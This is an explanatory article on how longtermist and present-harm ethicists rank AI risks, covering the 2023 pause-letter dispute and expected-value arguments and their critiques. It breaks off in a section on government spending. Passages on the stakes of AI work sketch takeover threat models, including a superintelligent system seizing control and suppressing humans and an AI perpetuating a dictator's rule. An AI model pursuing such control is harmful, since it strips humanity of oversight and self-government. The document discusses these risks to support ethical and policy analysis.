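# How longtermist and present-harm ethics rank the risks of AI

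## Two ways of deciding which AI risks come first

Ethicists disagree about which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) society should deal with first. Catastrophic-risk ethicists put first the risks that could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity's prospects, such as developers losing control of a very capable system. Present-harm ethicists put first the harms that AI systems already cause to identifiable people and groups, such as a biased program turning down a job applicant. "Ethicist" is used loosely here to include philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners, many of whom hold parts of both positions. The ranking matters in practice because anyone who drafts a rule for AI, such as one requiring a public authority to approve a system before its release, has to decide which harms the rule should address.

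### The terms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which grades risks by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would fare) and probability. An existential risk has the widest scope and the highest intensity, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. In Bostrom's AI example, someone gives a mathematical problem to a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to solve the problem, killing the person who asked.

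Bostrom put genocide in a different box of the same grid, as a "local terminal" risk, meaning one that destroys a people but not the species. He granted that past wars and epidemics were tragic for those they struck, but he called even the worst of them "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about whether that is the right standpoint.

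Catastrophic risk is a wider category with no agreed threshold. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time) will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, lists a model that helps someone make a biological weapon as one example. Most catastrophic-risk ethicists have in mind a scale much closer to all of humanity than to 50 people. California's threshold applies to a single incident, so it excludes damage that builds up over thousands of separate decisions, as algorithmic discrimination usually does.

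The most useful definitions for harm that has already happened are in *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD separates an AI incident, in which an AI system leads to actual harm, from an AI hazard, in which it plausibly could. Both definitions cover the same harms: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of labour and intellectual property law, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A documented present harm is an incident that somebody has recorded. One example is the post-traumatic stress of workers who filter the outputs of generative AI, which Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) raise in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so an untested hiring program that would probably discriminate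 is also a hazard.

Longtermism is a moral view that isn't specific to AI. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, where "long-term" can mean thousands or even millions of years. A longtermist might support research into giving superintelligent AI good values because those values could shape society for millennia, and still think other causes are just as pressing. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that nothing about what we do now matters more than how it affects the far future, according to Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Greaves and MacAskill defend it as a claim about both value and duty, and they think it holds even if the far future starts only a hundred years from now. A strong longtermist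 would therefore judge the same research on AI values chiefly by its effects after that first century, however much it helped people alive today.

### How the quarrel became public

The two groups have different origins. Present-harm research came out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. Much of it appears at a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and one of its best-known institutions is computer scientist Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute. Catastrophic-risk research has older roots in the problem of controlling machines, but many of the people who took it up came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill are among the movement's philosophers. The main groups campaigning on catastrophic risk include the Center for AI Safety and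 the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the former Skype executive Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023).

Two years before the public row, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models, which learn from large bodies of text to predict which words come next, could be too big. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They argued that text scraped from the internet overrepresents dominant and sometimes bigoted views, and that models trained on it pass those views on. They also said that language models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, so readers who find meaning in the output are fooling themselves.

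The paper questions throughout who bears the harm caused by AI. It asks why people in the Maldives, which are likely to be under water by 2100, should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

One of the paper's four authors, Margaret Mitchell, is listed on it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to a 2023 news report, *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, Google pushed the authors out over the paper, but that can only apply to Gebru and Mitchell, since Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington.

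The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". To support the claim that AI poses profound risks to society, they cited a list of research that included *Stochastic Parrots* and, directly below it, a book by Bostrom.

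Gebru and colleagues objected to the letter's citation of their paper. On 31 March they replied that the letter's risks were hypothetical, the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", and that it addressed none of the harms already occurring. They named worker exploitation and mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought the people with most at stake were immigrants facing "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have.

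Some of this criticism was unfair. "None" was too strong, because the signatories had asked about propaganda, called for liability when AI causes harm, and proposed watermarks on synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues said they agreed with. Nor did the letter contain the longtermist argument, which depends on how many people might live in the future; the critics inferred the ideology from the organisation behind the letter. They were right, however, that the letter did not address labour or data. The proposed pause also would not have helped the people they were concerned about. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that it would not affect systems already on the market, and those were the systems causing the harm.

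Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This time the accompanying texts mentioned present harms, though the sentence itself did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls for dealing with the damage people already feel. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble acknowledged a broad range of urgent risks and explained that people found the most severe ones hard to talk about.

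The executives' signatures gave critics another reason for suspicion. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how talk of extinction benefits a company. It advertises the product as powerful, can bring in rules that burden smaller rivals more, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. These benefits are a decent reason to discount what a chief executive says about the danger, but they do not show that the danger is unreal, since a company can profit from a true warning.

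The Future of Life Institute has since campaigned on both present harms and future risks. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter on licensing AI that covered both present harms and emerging threats. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it, and the call drew 134,015 signatures. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns of power concentrated in unaccountable institutions, which is close to a complaint made in the 2023 reply.

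### Why the usual labels mislead

Most writers call the two groups "AI ethics" and "AI safety", or "near-term" and "long-term". Bristow and colleagues find fault with all four labels. Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" does not describe only its opponents. If "safety" means only safety from extinction, then discrimination by police software is not a safety matter, even when it gets someone arrested. "Near-term" is wrong because bias and inequality will last for the foreseeable future, and the label hints that people who care about them are short-sighted.

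Of the labels used in this debate, "long-term" is now the most outdated. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), whose sympathies are mostly on the catastrophic-risk side, recounts that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to decide the course of civilisation, three decades away. By 2024 many estimates were in single-digit years, and forecasts have shortened again since. Häggström proposes dropping the word. He still accepts longtermist arguments but is less keen to use them in public debate, because it is simpler to point out that AI might kill everyone now alive within a matter of years, which is a reason to prioritise catastrophic risk that doesn't depend on concern for the far future.

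The two names also leave out other positions. Häggström adds the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that excessive caution will slow AI down. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, the accelerationist Yann LeCun teamed up with Melanie Mitchell, a researcher whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, against Bengio and Tegmark. The teams would probably have been different if the motion had been about whether companies should regulate themselves.

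### Likelihood, leverage and moral weight

Who sides with whom depends on the question, and the 2023 exchange mixed up three questions: what is likely, what people can change, and what matters morally. In their reply, Gebru and colleagues addressed all three within a page. They called the letter's powerful digital minds "imaginary", which is a claim about likelihood. They said the race to build larger systems was not a preordained path, which is a claim about what people can change. They also said concern should focus on exploitation, which is at least partly a moral claim.

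Bristow and colleagues think the dispute may come mainly from disagreement about likelihood. Catastrophic-risk researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while their critics put the probability close to zero for the foreseeable future. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". If she is right, the moral argument hardly matters, because even a strong longtermist has no reason to spend money preventing something that will not happen.

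Bostrom's original account also treats a risk as more serious, other things equal, if our actions can make it much more or less probable. In the documents of 2023, both sides thought that somebody could stop the AI race. The letter's signatories pointed out that society had already held back human cloning and the modification of the human germline, and they wanted it to do the same with AI. These documents do not fit very well with the stereotype that catastrophic-risk researchers see the future as partly out of anyone's hands, the product of geopolitics and competition, while present-harm researchers hold developers responsible for what they build.

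The last difference is in how each side assigns moral weight. Bristow and colleagues describe the catastrophic-risk side as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the interests of the greatest number, including future generations. They describe the present-harm side as prioritarian or egalitarian, giving special weight to people who are badly off or who carry an unfair share of the burdens. This is a fair first sketch, but a person can object to AI that might kill them without being a utilitarian.

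People often rank AI risks without saying which of these considerations they are relying on. In a remark that Häggström quotes, Hinton called the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but immediately added that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström complains that Gebru and the critic Émile Torres cut the second half of the remark when they quoted Hinton. By "more serious", Hinton could mean that replacement is likely enough to worry about, that it would be worse, or that there is still time to prevent it.

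Suppose a government can either repair a benefits system that wrongly cuts off 10,000 families or fund research that might prevent an AI takeover, but not both. One official will repair the benefits system because she thinks a takeover is impossible. A second will do the same because he puts the chance at one in twenty but doesn't expect the research to change it. A third believes the research would work but might still choose the families, because she thinks a state must first stop wronging the people it is wronging now. Only the third official has a moral disagreement with the catastrophic-risk ethicists, since evidence could change the other two officials' minds.

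## The argument from the size of the future

An official who believes that research could prevent an AI takeover still needs a reason to put it ahead of 10,000 families whose benefits the state has wrongly cut off. Longtermists find one in the number of people who might live after us. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, break the standard case into roughly three claims:

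1. People in the distant future matter morally, and their well-being doesn't count for less just because it comes later.
2. There could be vastly more of them than there are people alive today.
3. We can sometimes predictably affect whether they live, or how well they live.

Anyone who also accepts a duty to do good then has a strong reason to work on the far future. To claim that nothing matters more, a longtermist needs a way to weigh a small chance of an enormous benefit against a near-certain modest one. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3.

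### Time, numbers and influence

Most moral philosophers accept that people's welfare matters no less because they live later. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) describes a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences. It seems clear that we should save the two. Economists discount future money because they expect people to be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less. That reason doesn't apply to pain, which is no milder for someone born later.

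In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concede that even a modest discount on future well-being would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and 100 trillion lives spread evenly over the next million years count for about as much as 10 billion lives today. Economists are less united against such a discount than philosophers are. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed that the discount rate should be zero.

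Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future people using scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. Each scenario multiplies how long civilisation might last by how many lives its territory could support in a century. "Digital life" means conscious AI, which Greaves and MacAskill count because they assume such beings would matter at least about as much as humans do.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
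|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The smallest figure, 10¹⁴, is 100 trillion, or more than 10,000 future people for each person now alive. It assumes that humanity lasts a million years, which is within the normal range for a mammal species, and never leaves Earth. The larger scenarios dominate any average. A 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way alone adds 10³² lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill therefore settle on 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They know this looks speculative, so they also run their calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and digital minds.

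All these numbers describe how many people a place could hold. The philosopher David Thorstad, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Barrett and is one of longtermism's most persistent critics, thinks this is the wrong thing to measure. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that people no longer have as many children as their resources could support. In 2022, South Korean women had 1.1 children on average and Italian women had 1.3. He reports a projection in which worldwide fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, which would leave only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born.

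This is a good objection to treating 10¹⁴ as a cautious figure. It is a weaker reason to expect a small future, because projecting one fertility rate over thousands of years is also speculative, and even a 1% chance of 10¹⁴ lives adds a trillion to the expected number of future lives. Thorstad himself notes that digital minds programmed to value expansion might fill the available space in a way that humans would not.

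The remaining claim is that people today can influence the far future. Most of what anyone does seems to leave no predictable trace after a few centuries, and if that were true of everything, the size of the future would be irrelevant. Longtermists therefore look for what Greaves and MacAskill call persistent states, conditions that tend to last once the world is in them. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The wind rolls the ball unpredictably, but if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is a persistent state, so someone who makes it a little less likely has changed the far future without having to predict anything else about it.

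### What a billion dollars buys

To show that this beats helping people now, Greaves and MacAskill compare it with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria and save a life for around $4,000. They treat that rate as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near term.

Their AI estimate starts from the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century. Experts tend to put this at 1–10%, and they use 0.1% to be cautious. They then suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. That would cut the risk by 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the spending would save a billion lives on average, at a cost of $1 per life, compared with $4,000 for bednets. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, each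 dollar would save ten billion lives.

Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the effectiveness of AI safety work, and that the figure of 1% is their own judgement. It also dates from a time when only one major foundation focused on the problem, spending under $30 million a year. The field has grown a lot since, so the next billion dollars should reduce the risk by less than the first. But even if the figure is much too high, AI spending could still do as well as bednets. A billion dollars' worth of bednets saves 250,000 lives, and with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the same spending on AI would match that by cutting the risk by one in 400 million.

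In addition to work on AI risk, Greaves and MacAskill estimate the cost-effectiveness of two other ways of preventing extinction, finding the remaining large asteroids and preparing for pandemics. Both are more cost-effective than bednets under the larger estimates of the number of future lives, but less cost-effective if the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives. For a reader who gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds, the argument therefore depends on AI, the example with the least data behind it.

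The asteroid figures also show how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. With 10¹⁴ future lives, detecting asteroids costs more than $3 million per life on Greaves and MacAskill's numbers. In the same year, and also assuming 10¹⁴ lives, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put the cost of a system for deflecting asteroids at $400 per life. These are different projects, but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how likely an asteroid is to wipe everyone out. Since the same philosophers' estimates can differ by a factor of several thousand even for asteroids, which astronomers can count, the figure of $1 per life is too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

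### Why safety comes before speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had already used the size of the future to compare safety with technological progress. He estimated that if our descendants could settle the local supercluster of galaxies and run human minds on computers, every century of delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ fewer for each second. This seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

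Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which equals the expected loss from a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing all of it. So Bostrom said that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

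The same arithmetic implies that a pause in AI development would lose very little. A ten-year delay takes up one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing that future by more than one in 100 million, provided the delay creates no new dangers of its own. A company's promise that faster AI will cure diseases sooner carries almost no weight on this scale. Earlier cures would matter to people who are ill now, though, and the case for speed looks much stronger on moral views that count only existing people.

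### The centuries after this one

Thorstad grants longtermists that adding happy lives makes the world better and that expected value is the right way to decide. His main objection is to their calculation. He thinks surviving this century doesn't guarantee humanity the next million years, because later centuries will have dangers of their own.

He takes an example from Bostrom, who claimed in 2013 that if Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (one in 100 million) is worth 100 million lives. For all 10¹⁶ people to live, humanity has to survive for ten million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million in each century. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15–20%, so achieving Bostrom's cut would require the risk to fall about a hundred-thousandfold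 and then stay there. People alive today can't control the risk over that whole period, but they can influence it in this century and perhaps in the next few.

A constant risk of extinction greatly affects the AI comparison because it reduces the expected number of future lives. Suppose that the risk is 20% in every century and that each century would otherwise contain 10 billion lives. The chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, and three about 0.51. Over all future centuries these chances add up to 4, so the expected future is four centuries long and holds 40 billion lives, compared with 100 trillion in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate.

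In a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives a formula for the value of lowering the risk in this century alone: *fv*/*r*, where *f* is the cut in risk, *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century. For Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars, *f* is 0.00001, *v* is 10 billion lives and *r* is 0.2:

0.00001 × 10,000,000,000 ÷ 0.2 = 500,000 lives

The price has gone from $1 per life to $2,000.

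That is still half the price of saving a life with bednets, so the case for spending on AI safety survives the correction. But the correction removes the enormous margin that let Greaves and MacAskill rely on rough guesses. If the billion dollars averts fewer than one in 200 catastrophes, instead of one in 100, bednets save more lives per dollar.

Oddly, under this formula, expecting humanity to face one deadly technology after another weakens the longtermist case for protecting the future. With a constant risk of 1% per century, the price would be $100 per life, compared with $10 at a risk of 0.1%.

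Longtermists can reply that risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils". He thought humanity had gained the power to destroy itself before the wisdom to handle it, but might be safe for a very long time if it got through. The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, also expects humanity to mature. Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life at today's level. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, a tenth of a century.

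He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it only for a weekend and should spend whatever she can on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad doesn't find the reasons for expecting safety very convincing. Growing international unity, for example, would give decision-makers more reason to protect humanity as a whole, but the argument requires a much bigger change than unity could bring. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so he calculates that merging all countries into one would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important. He also doubts that economic growth will bring safety, because the technologies that longtermists fear most, such as AI and engineered viruses, get more dangerous as research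 advances, regardless of consumption.

He acknowledges in a footnote that he leaves out one route, in which AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. This is a big omission for ranking the risks of AI. If a well-designed superintelligence would make later centuries safe, then getting AI right has value that his numbers don't include. But that assumption is very optimistic, and longtermists themselves fear a single entity with that much control.

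The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has a quicker reply, that a 1% chance of the time of perils ending soon is enough. Thorstad quotes it in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025. In Greaves and MacAskill's terms, a 1% chance that humanity is safe after this century and goes on to have 10¹⁴ lives adds 10 million expected lives to what the billion dollars buys, which brings the cost per life back down to about $100. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that even if Thorstad's corrections make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable, it is still worth far more than anything we could do in the short term.

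Thorstad replies that 1% is a high credence to give this claim, because it requires that risk is very high now, will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and will then stay low without interruption for a million years or longer. He thinks most detailed stories about the distant future deserve almost no credence, since they contradict one another and can't all be likely. As an example, he invents a story in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time. The stakes would be huge, but we don't reorganise charity around preventing it.

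In a comment below the post, Yetter-Chappell replied that such stories are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. He added that Thorstad had called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive in his original paper, and that this doesn't show its probability is negligible. He is right about that inference, and Carol is a poor comparison, since people have at least some record of bringing dangerous technologies under control. But his reply shows only that a 1% credence would be enough, and Thorstad can still fairly ask why anyone should have it. They now disagree about the probability of the hypothesis, which neither of them can measure.

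### Not knowing which way we push

A longtermist also has to know whether an action will make the far future better or worse. A person who drives to the shops delays other drivers, which changes who meets whom and therefore who is born for the rest of history. She is clueless about whether the result will be good. Greaves and MacAskill think that these effects cancel out, since she has no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. They say that funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to insist that the work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

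Greaves and MacAskill also raise a harder case against themselves. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have backed the spread of Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. We may be overlooking something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a careful person can include "everything I haven't thought of" as a possibility in the calculation, and that it is still rational to act on the best assessment she can make. This is a fair defence of her rationality, but it doesn't show that the medieval longtermist's money would have been well spent. People deciding what to do about AI presumably want their decisions to turn out well, as well as to be rational.

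AI safety may provide another example. In 2021 Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley named OpenAI as one of two organisations working to give AI systems the right values. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a commercial race, and people who fear an AI catastrophe still disagree about whether the company has made one more or less likely.

Thorstad thinks his corrections make the problem of cluelessness worse. Many longtermists had hoped to escape it by concentrating on preventing extinction, which seemed clearly good. But if they overlooked at least three factors that each change the value of their work enormously, they have probably overlooked others.

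Greaves and MacAskill's best reply is that society could fund research into what helps the far future, or save money until a good opportunity comes up, instead of picking the right project today. Their argument fails completely only if it is nearly certain that no such opportunity exists or ever will. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be done, but it helps less with ranking the risks of AI now, because "do more research" is compatible with almost any ranking.

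### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Most of us think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires such gambles however small the chance, as long as the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

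They have two replies. The first is that avoiding fanaticism creates problems of its own. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a long series of gambles that starts with a modest but guaranteed benefit. Each later gamble is very slightly less likely to succeed than the last but offers a much larger benefit. Someone who accepts every step ends up with the fanatical gamble. To avoid that, they must reject a minute drop in the odds at some step, however large the prize, which also seems unreasonable.

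The other reply is that the odds in the AI case aren't that small. People wear helmets to reduce the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and nobody calls them fanatics. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending a billion dollars on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They accept that an individual donor is in a weaker position. If it takes $10 billion to buy that much safety, a $10,000 donation changes the odds by one in 100 billion.

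The limits Thorstad collects for when a probability is small enough to ignore range from one in 100,000, which the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in the eighteenth century, down to 5 in 10¹⁶, from the philosopher Bradley Monton. The chance that Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars would avert a catastrophe is at Condorcet's limit and far above Monton's. Thorstad warns that the chance of the best outcomes is smaller than it looks, because a donor has to multiply the probability of averting a catastrophe by the probabilities that the time of perils ends, that the future population is huge, and that the moral theory is correct. A few such factors can take even a generous estimate below the limit.

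The problem is more serious for a donor hoping to help fill the galaxy with people than for a government worried about AI. For somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, the tiny probability is the chance that one particular contribution changes the outcome, as with a single vote in an election, and not the chance of the catastrophe itself. A state that regulates every frontier developer in its territory is much more likely to change the outcome than a single contributor is, if there is a danger to avert.

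### From extinction to bad values that last

The calculations above treat catastrophe as extinction, or as something equally bad. Greaves and MacAskill chose AI partly because it could ruin the far future while leaving it full of people. They describe two ways this could happen. A superintelligent system might take control, permanently suppress human beings and settle the stars for its own purposes. Or an authoritarian state might build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers would prevent rebellions and coups. Before he died, the leader could hand power to an AI programmed with his goals. Because software can be copied indefinitely, this AI would never age or need an heir, and the leader's values could last as long as civilisation.

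This gives longtermists an answer to people who see nothing bad in the absence of future generations. A large population, possibly including many conscious AIs, will exist either way, and the work is meant to make their lives better. It also answers pessimists who expect most future lives to be miserable, since that misery would be a reason to improve those lives.

Danger in later centuries weakens this argument as well. A tyranny that faces a 20% chance of destruction in every century will last about five centuries on average, which is a terrible harm but not an astronomical one. The exception would be a ruler whose control is so complete that it removes the other dangers too, which would let the regime last much longer.

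On this argument, AI harms rank by how many beings they affect, how long the effects last and how much we can do about them. Extinction and permanent rule by a bad system come first. A biased hiring program ranks far lower because people can find the fault and replace the program. The ranking doesn't imply that rejected applicants count for less than anyone else, and Greaves and MacAskill explicitly deny that the good we can do in the near future is small in absolute terms.

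They compared AI safety with malaria prevention, though, and not with work on the harms that AI causes today. A campaign against biased hiring software would probably also save fewer lives per dollar than bednets. A present-harm ethicist who accepts that measure would therefore have trouble justifying the campaign, even if longtermism is wrong. Most would reject the measure because their complaint is that someone is wronging the people affected, and the cost of saving a life elsewhere doesn't address that complaint.

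How far the ranking extends is also an open question. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, which covers a few especially valuable uses of money and effort, and leave open whether a more sweeping version is true. The minimal version can justify a foundation's decision to fund AI safety without implying that a labour inspector should ignore hiring software. Schmidt and Barrett think the case is easier to make over the next few thousand years than over millions, because it needs fewer contested assumptions. They call this more modest view medium longtermism.

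Some present harms rank higher under medium longtermism. Schmidt and Barrett stress that institutions tend to reproduce themselves, and that many former colonies still struggle with the ones their colonisers set up. They also mention the fear that AI surveillance could let a dictator keep power for a very long time. A longtermist who takes this seriously has her own reasons to worry about the concentration of power and the "digital border walls" that Gebru and colleagues complained of in 2023. She might object to a face-recognition system at a border mainly because a government could later use it to prevent its own removal, whereas Gebru and colleagues object to what it does to the people it stops today.

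## Catastrophic risk when only people alive today count

Most of the lives in longtermist calculations are those of people who may never be born, and many of us doubt that failing to create someone is a loss to anybody. Person-affecting views formalise this doubt by holding that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's version, we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. If an AI system killed everyone next year, someone who holds such a view would count the eight billion or so people who died but not the 100 trillion who might have followed, because those people would never exist to lose anything.

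### Different policies, different people

Person-affecting views also exclude most of the future people who will in fact be born, because of the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on when each couple conceives, and any large policy changes that timing across a whole society. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a country choosing whether to conserve its natural resources or deplete them. Depletion makes people slightly better off now and much worse off in a few centuries. By then, the two policies would have produced entirely different populations. Conservation would not have been better for a woman born into the depleted country, because she would never have existed. If the people of her generation have lives worth living, then on a person-affecting view depletion has harmed none of them.

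A strict person-affecting view weakens the longtermist argument about a dictator who uses AI to rule for thousands of years. The people living under his regime in the year 2500 would not have existed without it, so on this view it does not wrong them. It wrongs only the people alive when it takes over and perhaps their first few children. Many defenders of the view make an exception for lives so miserable that they are worse than never existing, and under that exception the cruellest regimes would wrong future people too.

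Most people still think depletion is wrong, which is a serious objection to person-affecting views. The alternative is an impersonal view, which ranks outcomes regardless of whom they are worse for. But impersonal views lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one made up of a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Both approaches have implications that are hard to accept, so it is useful to know how much of the concern about AI catastrophe is still justified if only people alive today count.

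### Eight billion lives at stake

Much of the case for worrying about catastrophic AI risk remains when only people alive today count. A 1% chance of AI killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Some researchers put the chance far higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, which is a risk to people alive now.

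The comparison with bednets is closer, however, when eight billion lives are at stake instead of 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's billion dollars for AI safety would then save 80,000 lives on average, or one for every $12,500, compared with $4,000 for bednets. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% instead of the 0.1% they assumed, AI safety saves a life for $1,250, which is less than bednets cost. The two cost the same per life at a risk of about 0.3%, provided that the catastrophe would come while today's people are still alive. So on a person-affecting view, the ranking depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it would happen, both of which longtermists could leave vague.

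### What a government should spend

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley say they think longtermism is the wrong argument to put to a democratic government, because it would justify policies that voters would reject. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Shulman and Thornley argue instead from cost-benefit analysis, which the US government already uses for road safety and pollution.

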